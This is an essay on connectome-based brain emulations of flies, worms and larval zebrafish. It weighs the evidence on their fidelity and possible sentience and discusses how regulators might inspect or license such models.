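Shiu and colleagues tested the model on flies genetically modified so that light could switch chosen neurons on or off. In the largest test, which covered 106 cell types, the model predicted that 11 would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of those did so in live flies. Four of the other 95 also produced some extension. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. Predicting no extension every time would have scored 87%, because most of the cell types don't cause it.

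Other tests were more demanding. Biologists had thought a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong, and live flies behaved that way. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, and the model correctly predicted that only one group would activate it strongly. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in one run out of 100, compared with every run under the real wiring.

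Experiments agreed with 91% of the model's 164 testable predictions, or 84% excluding the test of 106 cell types. That is remarkable for a model with one tuned parameter, but the predictions concern only two circuits. As one would expect, the model did badly on inhibitory neurons, because inhibiting a cell that is already silent has no effect, and on a cell that probably works through neuropeptides. It also depends on treating glutamate as inhibitory, which is not always true in flies. If glutamate is treated as excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppress feeding in the model.

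*Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, reports that *Cell* published a complete, proofread wiring map of a male fly's nervous system in September 2026, with 166,700 neurons. Unlike FlyWire, this map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, whose roughly 33,000 neurons help turn the brain's commands into leg and wing movements. A model built on it could in principle compute the leg movements that the 2024 model had to leave out.

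### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds. Andregg, who runs the company, claimed that it had uploaded a fruit fly (*We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, 2026). Philip Shiu, first author on the 2024 paper, now works at Eon.

The system joins Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body, in a repeating loop:

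1. Something happens to the body, such as a leg touching sugar or dust settling on the antennae, and the program stimulates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few hand-picked descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. One sets forward speed and others set the direction of turning.
4. Movement controllers, trained in advance, carry out the command. The body moves, and what it senses changes.

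Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly has "91% behavior accuracy". That figure comes from the 2024 paper and is for predictions about feeding and grooming circuits in a brain model with no body. Nobody had scored the embodied fly's behaviour against a real fly's. An earlier announcement, which Human Progress appears to have reposted, gave the brain model's accuracy as 95%. Троицкий вариант points out that the 95% figure isn't in the 2024 paper. It may come from the 101 correct answers out of 106.

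The company did publish caveats. Andregg acknowledged that the builders could not trace the motor neurons, because nobody had scanned the fly's body, and that the model cannot form long-term memories. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly a work in progress and a first step. The post compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals. It says the team chose some links between brain and body fairly arbitrarily and that the visual activity in the video is partly decorative. It also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

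Neuroscientists objected mainly to the word "upload". The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argues that such a body will turn almost any signal, even the output of a random number generator, into what looks like a fly walking. A short script with the rules "if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk" would have produced much the same video. In a later experiment, a worm's connectome made a virtual fly walk. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another realistic virtual fly, which walks and flies using a network trained to imitate fly movements, without a copy of a fly's brain.

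The foundation would instead ask whether the model's neurons behave like a fly's. A real fly has an internal compass, a pattern of activity that tracks the direction it is facing, and an emulation ought to have one too. An upload of a particular fly should also have that fly's memories. Andregg told The Verge in reply that uploading comes in different levels. But if so, any brain model built from real wiring is a partial upload, including the one Shiu published two years earlier, and the term is no longer very informative.

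The critics are right about the video, and by mid-October 2026 Eon had no peer-reviewed paper that might answer them. Their objection does not discredit the brain model, which is supported by experiments on live flies. But it does mean that the walking and grooming should not count as evidence for or against sentience. If anything in Eon's system could feel, it would be the brain model, which was already available in 2024 without the publicity.

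### What insects and worms may feel

Nociception is the unconscious detection and avoidance of harm, whereas pain is an unpleasant experience. Fruit flies clearly have nociception. *Edible insects*, a 2018 review, describes fruit fly neurons that respond to heat and pressure through molecular mechanisms similar to those in other animals, but leaves open whether a larva's brain is involved in perceiving the harm. It adds that flies have become popular for screening painkillers, partly because the law restricts such work on vertebrates.

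Biologists look for pain by checking for signs that would be hard to explain by reflex alone. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* uses a framework of eight such signs. Bees, wasps and ants already met four: they have nociceptors, they have brain regions that combine information from different senses, they weigh harm against reward, and they learn from bad experiences. The bumblebee experiment added a fifth, self-protective behaviour that requires the brain. Meeting five may be enough for the framework's label of "strong evidence for pain", though the paper also says that no behaviour can show for certain that an animal feels pain.

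Other insects provide similar evidence. Cockroaches have pain-like defences that signals from the brain can turn up or down. *Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research* reports that a review by Gibbons and colleagues, which covered cockroaches, found no definitive proof of pain but enough evidence to justify precaution. Elwood (2023), in *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, considers the behaviour of insects and crustaceans consistent with pain, and that of spiders less so. However, *Edible Insects as Food*, a 2022 review, found no clear consensus that insects have subjective experiences.

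Birch's test of a realistic possibility of sentience doesn't require consensus. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023), which Birch co-authored, concludes that at least some insects might plausibly feel pain. Adult flies seem to qualify as sentience candidates under Birch's test, though by a smaller margin than crabs.

The case for worms is weaker. *C. elegans* learns to avoid smells and temperatures that it associates with harm, and it has sleep-like states, so its behavior isn't all fixed reflexes. But with only about 150 neurons in its head, it is unlikely to have the integrating brain regions on the list of signs, and learned avoidance is common in very simple animals. At most, the worm looks like an investigation priority in Birch's terms. If so, even a perfect worm emulation would not be a sentience candidate.

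### Whether the fly models are sentience candidates

The argument that someone has already crossed a line is short:

1. Adult flies are sentience candidates.
2. An emulation of a sentience candidate is a sentience candidate too.
3. The existing fly models are emulations.

Soon after Eon's announcement, and in response to it, Braathen argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the company had fully copied a fly's brain, so the copy should in theory feel pleasure and pain. One person who replied leaned towards agreeing, but became much less confident after reading Eon's technical post.

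The first premise is disputed but reasonable, given how low Birch's standard is. The second combines that standard with Sandberg's principle of analogy, and is less secure than it looks because the uncertainties multiply. If someone thinks there is a one-in-five chance that flies feel anything, and a one-in-five chance that a faithful emulation feels whatever its original felt, the chance that an emulated fly feels anything is one in 25. That might still be realistic enough to act on, but an emulation doesn't automatically inherit the status of a borderline animal. The second premise would be much safer for a mouse, because hardly anyone doubts that mice feel pain.

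Contrary evidence also overrides Sandberg's principle, and his simplest example of such evidence was a model whose electrical activity looks nothing like the animal's. Shiu's model fits that description. In a living fly, some sensory neurons fire once or twice a second without any stimulus, but every neuron in the model is silent until someone stimulates it, so nothing in the model corresponds to being awake.

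The model also lacks several of the features that make flies candidates for sentience. It can't learn from harm, because its connections never change. It does weigh good against bad in a limited sense, since bitter input cancels the effect of sugar. A functionalist with a broad definition of valence, the good or bad quality of an experience, could see this as the beginnings of valence. But the weighing amounts to adding positive and negative numbers, and the model has no hunger, so its output is the same whether a real fly would be starving or full.

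The third premise is narrowly false by the field's minimum standard. Shiu's model meets every requirement except the one on cell types, if 90% of the neurons is enough. It distinguishes only excitatory from inhibitory neurons, a distinction Zanichelli and colleagues class as "most basic". BAAIWorm fails more clearly because it includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons.

The argument therefore fails for now, mostly because the models are crude, but that could change quickly. Another 2024 model, of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, already gives each cell type its own properties. After being trained to detect motion, it reproduced known features of how real fly neurons respond. Within a few years, someone might extend this method to the whole brain and add spontaneous activity and learning. That would remove most of the objections above, but not the doubt about whether software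 can feel anything.

### Which proposals would cover them, and what precaution would mean

Bradley and Saad's low threshold is the proposed limit most likely to cover the existing fly models, though someone could reasonably dispute that it covers a brain with no spontaneous activity.

Metzinger's moratorium would penalise developers for admitting that there might be a risk, because it depends on whether researchers know of the risk. Andregg wrote of the fly's possible experience that "we take the possibility seriously", which a prosecutor could quote as evidence of that knowledge. A laboratory that ran an identical model without comment would have a better defence.

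Sandberg's principle ties the standing of an emulated fly to that of real flies. Crump and colleagues want researchers to reconsider the welfare of insects in experiments, and better treatment of real flies would raise the standard for emulated ones. Birch's categories would support modest precautions now. If a fly model is an investigation priority, its builders shouldn't wait for proof that it suffers before finding out which fly-like states it can enter.

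Andregg says that Eon is working to give its fly a rich environment instead of a test box. The intention is good, but this would do little for a model that has no hunger, can't learn and has no activity once its input stops. It would be more useful to avoid stimulating its harm-signalling neurons for long periods without a scientific reason. That takes almost no effort and would become more important as the models improved.

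Precautions like these are easier to ask of a company than of the public. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reports that within days of the male fly map's release, a software engineer had connected a model based on it to the video game *Doom*. Each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and the program stimulates two dopamine cells as reinforcement whenever the player takes damage. The engineer released the code for anyone to run. A notification rule for flies would reach Eon and the large laboratories but have little effect on people who download a published map and run a model based on it at home.

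## How an inspector could tell that a simulation has crossed a line

An inspector would first see how a virtual animal moves. Its movement is poor evidence of what kind of model controls it, as the worm-driven fly mentioned earlier shows.

### A worm's nervous system in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built that hybrid as a warning. They simulated the worm's whole nervous system and set the strength and sign of each connection much as Shiu and colleagues had for the fly. The hybrid's body was a physics model of a fly, with 42 actuators in its six legs and 148 sensors for the position and movement of its legs and body.

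The team spread the sensor readings at random over the worm's 82 sensory neurons, ignoring whether a neuron normally detects touch or chemicals. They added an artificial neural network that turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's joints. They trained only this added network, using reinforcement learning to reward it for imitating the recorded leg movements of real flies.

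When a model used a worm's wiring to control a virtual fly, the fly walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has in its whole body. The worm's wiring can't be a copy of the fly's walking circuits, so lifelike walking doesn't show that a model contains a working copy of the animal's brain.

Brunton and colleagues also believe that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, since all the learning took place elsewhere. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The journal eLife published the preprint, *The digital sphinx*, with its reviews in August 2026 and called the evidence for the basic claim solid. One reviewer still wanted controls that replaced the worm's network with a random one, a shuffled version of the worm's own wiring, and a simpler dynamical system.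 Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus made a similar point about Eon's fly in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, saying that any random network might make that body walk.

Two reviewers questioned how far the result extends. Worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's network may have supplied a real rhythm that the trained network turned into steps. Getting the same wiring to navigate by sight would probably be harder. If so, the experiment discredits walking as evidence but gives less reason to doubt richer behaviour.

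One of them also asked how the team could have known that the model was meaningless if they hadn't designed it that way. If they had used a fly's brain and connected its senses correctly, would anything in the results have shown whether the model was any good? An inspector would have to answer that question about every serious application.

### Four tests of a brain copy

Zanichelli and colleagues want evaluations to combine three tests of an emulation, covering its predictions of neural activity, its behaviour in a body and its responses to controlled disturbances. An inspector could add the reviewers' shuffled-wiring test as a fourth.

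| Test | What a pass helps to rule out | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predict neural activity that the developers have not seen | A model that moves correctly but has the wrong activity inside | Unpublished recordings from living animals |
| Respond as the animal does when someone stimulates or silences chosen neurons | A model that captures which neurons are active together, but not which affect which | Experiments on the same neurons in living animals |
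| Perform worse when the wiring is shuffled | A system whose body or trained parts do all the work | The full code, and measured ranges for the model's settings |
| Behave like the animal in new situations | A script, or a network that has memorised its training examples | Observations of real animals in situations the developers couldn't prepare for |

The activity test can reveal errors that a performance score misses. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) describes models of the fly's visual system that were all trained on the same task. Two groups of these models had almost identical average errors, 5.30 and 5.32, but one type of motion-detecting neuron preferred opposite directions in the two groups. At least one group must have that neuron wrong, and recordings from a fly could show which. Even so, a network trained only to forecast recordings might pass the activity test without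 reproducing any of the causes of the neural activity.

If neurons A and B are always active together, A may drive B, or a third neuron may drive both. An inspector can test whether the model has the right explanation by silencing A in both the animal and the model and comparing what happens to B. Shiu and colleagues' experiments on feeding and grooming in live flies were tests of this kind, and they are the best evidence for any whole-brain model so far. But auditing a mouse emulation this way would require experiments on mice, and most of the equivalent experiments for a human emulation would be unethical.

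The result of testing a simulation in new situations depends on which situations the inspector chooses. The Carboncopies Foundation points out that an environment may offer only one sensible action at each moment, so a model never has to decide anything. It also asks whether a model's internal activity matches the animal's when the animal isn't performing a task. An inspector could start by replacing the brain model's output with noise. If the virtual animal still walks and grooms, those behaviours are no evidence about the brain model. A failed test is harder to interpret, because a poor virtual body could make a good brain copy behave badly.

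### What a shuffle test can show

A simulated animal's behaviour may not come from its wiring, even when the wiring is copied from the right species. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, built a controller with the same structure as the complete connectome of an adult fly and used reinforcement learning to make it move a fly's body. The obvious way to test how much such a controller depends on the wiring is to shuffle the connections, but the result also depends on how the shuffling is done and how the rest of the model is tuned.

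In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) put a simplified fly connectome into simulated foraging animals and evolved them for 600 generations alongside animals with shuffled wiring. The shuffled networks did better at the final check, though not on average over the whole run. Two standard ways of shuffling had sent more than 10% of the output from smell neurons straight to the motor neurons, compared with 0.012% in the real wiring, and this shortcut helped with foraging. When Park shuffled only the interior and left the sensory and motor connections alone, the difference in average fitness almost disappeared. An inspector who used a standard shuffle could have concluded that the real wiring was useless.

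The opposite mistake is easier to make. Modellers often adjust the settings that a wiring map leaves open until the real wiring works, and then use the same settings for the shuffled version. Liu compared this practice with two fairer ones in a model of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells:

1. With settings tuned on the real wiring, the real version remembered smells more accurately than the shuffled one, by 9 percentage points.
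2. With each version tuned separately, the real wiring still won by 9 points.
3. With each version tuned separately, but only within a range consistent with biological data, the real wiring lost by 9 points.

The reversal came from one setting, the share of active cells that belong to a particular subtype, which imaging suggests is about 44%. Around that value, the model with real wiring learned adequately under only 1 of 120 combinations of settings, while the shuffled versions did so under roughly a third. Flies do learn smells, so Liu attributes the result to something important missing from the model rather than to bad wiring in the fly.

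Other results were much more robust. In a model of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing, the real wiring could hold a heading in the dark with 42% of the settings. Wiring that Liu shuffled across the whole circuit failed in all 400 attempts. Liu's and Park's papers are both preprints about simplified models, but together they give a regulator good reason to specify the shuffle test in detail. The inspector should tune the real and shuffled versions separately, keep the settings within measured ranges, and check that the real version still works within those ranges.

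Comparisons between real and random wiring also depend on how training starts. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), the apparent advantage of real wiring nearly vanished once both networks began from the same random settings and the random network kept each neuron's number of connections. The results also depend on what is measured. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) compared a fly larva's wiring with 1,000 shuffled versions. The network's overall response depended on the number and strength of each neuron's connections, while the routing of inputs depended on the exact wiring.

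A model may do equally well after shuffling because almost any network can do the task, as may be the case with walking in the virtual fly. The task is then a poor test of whether the model is a good copy, and the inspector needs to choose another.

### Species, fidelity and sentience are separate questions

An inspector might want to know which species a model copies, how faithful the copy is, and whether the model is sentient. The inspector can identify the species mostly from records and files. The tests above help assess fidelity, but none of them can determine whether the model is sentient.

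The inspector should determine a simulation's species by where its wiring came from. The hybrid in Brunton and colleagues' experiment has a worm's wiring but looks like a fly in the video. A species rule based on appearance would misclassify it, and could also miss a mouse brain connected to a robot arm.

Fidelity includes what the model contains and how closely it matches the animal. The 2025 minimum covers only the contents, which an inspector can check by reading the files. Checking accuracy requires the tests, and a developer could make the model fail them by changing a few settings, then restore those settings after the inspector had left. The contents are therefore the better basis for deciding which models need a licence, and the licence conditions can deal with accuracy.

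### A consciousness measure in simulated brains

Doctors face a version of the third question with patients who can't respond. One measure they can use is the perturbational complexity index. A magnetic pulse disturbs the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record how the disturbance spreads. Software marks each location as active or inactive at each moment and calculates how far the pattern can be compressed. The score is high when the response spreads widely and varies between regions, and low when it stays in one place or is the same everywhere, because those patterns compress well.

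The scale was developed on people. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* gives ranges of 0.19 to 0.31 for patients in a vegetative state and 0.32 to 0.49 for minimally conscious patients. According to *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, highly complex responses score close to 1.

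Researchers can calculate the index for a simulation by exciting one part of it. Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) did this in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, using a model of the human brain with equations for the average activity of 68 regions and no individual neurons. They ran the model 60 times in each condition, and simulated wakefulness scored higher than simulated deep sleep or anaesthesia, as it does in people. They were checking a model of how anaesthetics work and didn't claim that the simulation was conscious.

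A model this crude can reproduce the difference between waking and sleeping brains. That is encouraging for research on anaesthetics, but it counts against using the index as a test of sentience in software. Either the model has some experience, which few people would accept on this evidence, or the index detects a pattern of activity that accompanies consciousness in people but can also occur without it. *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* applied the same kind of measure to brain cells in a dish. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability* (2025) used a different index, which also distinguished brain states in signals from a model with little biological detail.

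A developer could also change the score fairly easily. In *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, the score fell sharply when the modellers raised a single setting, which controls how much neurons slow down after firing. According to *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025), noise and malfunction can inflate the raw score of an artificial agent.

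Scores overlap heavily even among models fitted to real patients. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity*, which uses a different scale, reports average scores of 130 for models of healthy people and 116 for models of unresponsive patients. The standard deviation within each group was more than 20, so one model's score would be weak evidence of which group it came from.

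The index reflects ideas similar to those of integrated information theory, which, as usually interpreted, rules out consciousness in software on ordinary computers, whatever the score. Someone who rejects the theory needs another reason to trust the index outside living brains. *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics* (2025) describes a related property, responsiveness to disturbance, as "merely a necessary signature of consciousness". On that view, a high score would not establish sentience, though a low one might count weakly against it.

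The index would be more useful as a test of fidelity. An inspector could compare an emulated mouse's score with scores from living mice, awake and anaesthetised. A score matching those of the awake mice would suggest that the emulation has something like a waking state. Deciding whether it feels awake would still require a judgement about theories of sentience, and Birch's category of sentience candidates is meant to handle such judgements.

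### Who would inspect, and what they could check

Few people could carry out these tests. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the field has at most about 5,000 people, even counting the neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software, so most qualified inspectors would be judging colleagues or competitors. Philip Shiu, for example, co-authored the report that proposed the minimum standard and is also head of engineering at Eon Systems. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but a regulator shouldn't rely on a developer's own staff to interpret the standard.

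One solution is to divide the work. Officials who already inspect animal laboratories could examine records and judge how severe an experiment was. An independent laboratory could run the technical tests, using recordings it kept secret. The laboratory would need a steady supply of new recordings, because developers could train their models on any that became public.

Before the first run, a developer could declare the source of the wiring and recordings, the number of neurons and synapses, and which settings came from measurements and which from training. The inspector could compare the wiring with published maps, count the neurons, and rerun a short stretch of the simulation to see whether the results matched the log. The logs should also show how much simulated time each copy had run and whether anyone had stimulated its harm-sensing neurons.

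Scientists already do much of this voluntarily. Brunton and colleagues published all their code. Park fixed the protocol for each experiment before collecting its data, recorded digital fingerprints of the simulation software, and kept a dated log that includes a retraction and a correction. A fingerprint can show that the model under test is the one the developer declared, but it can't rule out another copy on a different machine, and a fly model is small enough to hide on one.

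### Why developers might claim too much or too little

For now, developers have more to gain from exaggeration. A company that says it has uploaded an animal attracts attention and perhaps investors, but the Carboncopies Foundation fears that the whole field will lose trust as a result. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that Eon's system is "not a full blown copy of a fly". He said the company had partly wanted to show that the work was exciting and no longer science fiction, but that he would personally prefer to call the system a digital twin or an embodied model.

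Under a ban, companies would instead have an incentive to understate what they had built. "Digital twin" and "embodied model" are the more accurate terms for Eon's fly, but a company could also use them to try to keep a much better mouse emulation outside the law. Its lawyers could also repeat the critics' objections to Eon's video, even though those objections would be irrelevant if the brain model itself were good.

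A rule should therefore depend on what a model contains, whatever its developer calls it, and should penalise lying about where its wiring came from. A public claim to have uploaded a mouse would still be a good reason to inspect the files.

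## The larval zebrafish, the first vertebrate in the sequence

The best tests of a brain model compare it with recordings from the living animal, and these are easier to get from the larval zebrafish than from any other vertebrate. At a week old the fish is about 4 millimetres long and nearly transparent, with a brain of 0.08 cubic millimetres, so a microscope can follow neurons through most of the brain without surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues add that larvae breathe through their skin until about day 15, which lets researchers hold one still in gel without anaesthetic. Pigment usually blocks the view after a week or two, and the brain grows from 100,000 neurons in the larva to some 10 million in the adult.

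The zebrafish larva is the first animal in the sequence that research law already protects. In Europe, that protection begins at almost exactly the age when laboratories record its brain activity.

### Recordings and wiring from the same fish

In 2013 a team recorded about 80,000 larval neurons together, roughly once a second. The coverage was wide, but the sampling was very slow, since some of these neurons fire 40 or 50 times a second. Newer indicators that respond to voltage allow more than 200 scans a second, but so far only across a quarter to a third of the brain, and the data come from a single fish. In nearly all such recordings, researchers have to hold the head in place, because a free larva can reach 10 centimetres a second and turn at almost two full circles a second. They therefore know much less about the brain of a fish that is hunting.

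The main advance of 2026 is a draft wiring map of a six-day-old larva whose brain activity the researchers had recorded while it was alive. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a joint project with Harvard and Google, reports that the map covers about 140,000 neurons. Chen (2026), in *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain*, reports that the team can look up both the activity and the connections of most neurons in the brain. In 1979 Francis Crick said it was no use asking for things like the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. The larval work covers a whole brain, though one with less than a tenth of that volume.

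The map isn't finished. Proofreading it will take about 35 person-years, and laboratories that get early access must agree not to submit papers based on it before December 2027. If the count of 140,000 neurons is correct, the larva has about as many as an adult fly, and a limit based on neuron count could not separate the two.

A second map, Fish1, comes from a seven-day-old larva. Harvard and Google have opened it to outside proofreaders. Its advantage is that genetic labels show which of some 41,000 neurons excite their targets and which inhibit them. The builders of the fly model had to infer this from microscope images. Harvard, the Institut de la Vision and Konstanz University have released a third dataset, Fish1.5, which covers both wiring and activity in a single larva, though only for part of the brain.

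### Predicting the next half-minute

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) turned one of these recordings into a public forecasting contest. The researchers showed a six-day-old larva nine kinds of visual scene over two hours, including drifting stripes, flashes and darkness. Electrodes on its tail picked up attempts to swim, and in some scenes the stripes moved in response, as the view would for a swimming fish. The resulting table records the activity of 71,721 neurons over 7,879 time steps of 0.914 seconds each.

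A model receives either 4 or 256 steps of activity (about four seconds or four minutes) and must predict the next 32 steps, about half a minute. Its score at each predicted step is the mean absolute error, which is the absolute difference between predicted and recorded activity, averaged over all neurons and all starting times in the test data. The team trained the models on 70% of the data from each of eight conditions and kept the ninth, in which light fell on one side or the other, entirely for testing.

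Two simple baselines help measure how much a model has learned. One repeats each neuron's recent average, and the other uses its average response when the fish saw the same scene before. Most models beat both overall, but with four seconds of context, only 53 of 120 runs beat the second baseline at the end of the half-minute. With longer context, distant predictions improved and most models performed about equally well.

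Models that treated each neuron separately did about as well as a comparable model that could combine information across neurons. Since a brain works by neurons affecting one another, this suggests that the models were missing much of that interaction. Errors also clustered in the pallium, a forebrain region that probably plays a role in learning and memory. A model can therefore predict well on average and still predict poorly in the region that matters most for an animal's inner life, if it has one.

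The microscope missed cells on the underside of the brain, and one scan a second is about a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. Nobody knows how low the models' prediction error could go, because some brain activity is random. Lueckmann and colleagues expect models trained on this fish to do worse on other fish, and training the video-based model first on two others did not improve it.

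Later work has mostly continued with forecasting. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an average error below 0.02 for the next time step, but it used different recordings and a different measure of activity, so this figure can't be compared with the benchmark's results. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a model for the benchmark that adjusts each neuron's biophysical settings as its activity changes and learns a substitute for the missing wiring map. All these forecasting models are simulations in the strict sense.

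### An eye circuit and a swimming robot

A model by Vishwanathan and colleagues does use real wiring, though only from a small part of the brainstem. Some neurons there keep firing after a fish flicks its eyes to a new position, which holds the eyes in place. The team mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in and around the circuit these neurons form. They set the strength of each connection by its share of the receiving neuron's incoming synapses, so a connection with 10 of 100 synapses got a weight of one-tenth. They used earlier studies to determine which groups of cells excite and which inhibit.

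They then compared the model with recordings from 20 other larvae. The model correctly predicted how strongly each group of neurons responds to eye position, even though its wiring came from a single fish. This is encouraging evidence that structure can predict function, at least in a circuit with a simple job. The model represents each neuron by a firing rate in a linear equation, without spikes, and includes only a few per cent of the brain.

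The best-known embodied model, simZFish, has the opposite strengths. Its virtual body has seven segments, a tail fin and two cameras for eyes, and it swims in simulated water. Each unit in its neural network represents a whole group of neurons. The builders based the network on recordings of 3,070 neurons in 12 fish and on the behaviour of 38 fish. When the scene drifts, the model swims to hold its position, as a larva does. The team also built a robot on the same design, which held its position in moving water using only vision.

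Researchers value simZFish because they can alter it in ways they can't alter a fish. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review, says simZFish's builders changed features of the controller one at a time to show how closely body and neural circuits work together. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses simZFish to generate artificial recordings. Because the circuit behind these recordings is known, researchers can check whether a method for inferring circuits from activity gets the circuit right.

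None of these models is a minimal brain emulation. A model that combined the new wiring map with point neurons might be the first such emulation of a vertebrate brain, and comparing it with the activity recorded from the same fish would be a demanding test.

### Whether fish, and young larvae, feel pain

Most of the evidence on fish pain comes from adults. The biologist Lynne Sneddon and her colleagues injected acid or bee venom into the lips of trout. The fish rocked, rubbed their lips on the gravel and took much longer to start feeding again than fish injected with salt water. Morphine reduced the rocking and rubbing. In another experiment, zebrafish injected with acid spent time in a bare chamber they normally avoided when its water contained painkiller. That is hard to explain as a reflex, because the fish gave up a chamber they preferred in exchange for relief.

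Sceptics such as the neuroscientist Brian Key argue that people need a cortex to feel pain and that fish don't have one. They add that morphine can dull reflexes without relieving any feeling, and that fish often resume normal behaviour soon after injuries that would disable a person.

The point about morphine is fair, and it weakens any experiment that shows only a change in reflexes. The argument from the cortex is less convincing. Birds have no layered cortex like a mammal's, yet few people doubt that they feel pain, so other tissue can apparently support it. The real disagreement is over whether the fish pallium or midbrain does so, and anatomy alone can't settle that. Birch doesn't need it settled, because adult zebrafish clearly meet his standard of a realistic possibility.

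Larvae at five to seven days are a harder case. Zanichelli and colleagues report that larvae learn to ignore repeated stimuli from about day five, and that they can learn to avoid places where they received electric shocks. Other experiments found that five-day-old larvae become less active in dilute acid, and that some painkillers prevent this. More suggestively, larvae stop trying to swim when swimming has no effect, a behaviour that one scene in ZAPBench relies on. A person who did that might feel defeated, but a larva may just be saving energy.

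On the other hand, a larva's brain is still developing quickly, its memory is limited, and larvae don't start to gather in groups until day nine or ten. We also can't assume that the results of adult experiments apply to larvae, which have a hundredth as many neurons. A six-day-old larva looks like either a weak sentience candidate or a strong investigation priority, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour one over the other. The uncertainty about software adds to this, as it does for flies.

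### How a few days decide which rule applies

European law protects fish larvae once they can feed independently. Under the European Commission's instructions for animal-use statistics, laboratories should count zebrafish kept at about 28 °C from five days after fertilisation. The temperature matters because larvae develop more slowly in cooler water. The legal test is still whether a larva can feed, even if it doesn't yet need to because it can live on its yolk for some days. The fish in ZAPBench had food available after day four.

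If a ban on emulation borrowed the European list, the age of the original fish would decide whether it applied.

| Source of the data | Age of the larva | Under the European count |
|---|---|---|
| First whole-brain scan to show synapses | 5 days | On the line |
| ZAPBench and Fish Fire&Wire | 6 days | Protected |
| Fish1 and Fish1.5 | 7 days | Protected |

A developer could try to avoid the ban by copying a four-day-old larva. Such a fish can already swim, but it is only about to develop the learning that makes older larvae interesting, and the project would need an expensive new brain map. The exempt brain would probably feel about as much, or as little, as it would two days later. Feeding is a practical sign that a larva has begun to live on its own, but nobody has shown that pain begins when feeding does.

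Protection starts earlier in American practice, where the Public Health Service (PHS) Policy applies to egg-laying vertebrates from hatching, usually around day three in zebrafish. A four-day-old larva can therefore be covered by the American rules but not the European ones, if the PHS funds the work.

The age test is even stranger when applied to an emulation, which never eats and, unless its builders model growth, stays at the stage at which they copied it. An emulated four-day-old larva that ran for a simulated month would have a month of experience but still have the anatomy of a four-day-old. The directive already covers some younger larvae that will live past the threshold, so a drafter might want to count simulated time as well. It would be odd for a ban to be that precise about an animal whose sentience is so uncertain. Precision matters much less for a licence, because the regulator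 could cover every zebrafish from hatching and ask for little paperwork at the youngest ages.

### The cost of stopping here, and what the fly could replace

A ban on emulating fish would leave the animal experiments legal. Laboratories could still record activity in a larva's brain, kill the fish and map its wiring, but they could not run a whole-brain model built from the map to see whether it reproduced the recorded activity. That comparison is the most direct test in a vertebrate of whether brain structure can predict function. Among vertebrates, only the larval zebrafish currently allows it across nearly the whole brain, though *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult, may eventually allow it too.

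A ban on emulating larval zebrafish would mainly hold back the development of emulation methods. Zanichelli and colleagues concede that larval zebrafish have little clinical or industrial use, and value emulating them chiefly as proof that a vertebrate can be emulated. If the same ban also covered mammals, nobody could use that proof to emulate a mouse. The findings would still help neuroscientists interpret wiring maps of mammals, which they will keep making regardless.

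The fly could supply some of the same lessons, and its wiring is much better mapped than the fish's. FlyWire has proofread its map of the brain, and SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that another team published a single map of the brain and nerve cord in June 2026. Flies also do more than week-old fish, including courtship and fighting, and biologists have excellent genetic tools for controlling their neurons.

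The difficulty with the fly is recording its brain activity, because air-filled tubes run through the brain and scatter light, and the cell bodies are only a few thousandths of a millimetre across. One team removed the tubes surgically and scanned the whole brain 28 times a second, but its images were too coarse in depth to separate individual cells. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest using a microscope to record the cell bodies in the brain's outer layer, where most of them lie, and then mapping the wiring of the same fly. If that worked, the fly would provide a similar test of whether wiring predicts activity, with less legal difficulty.

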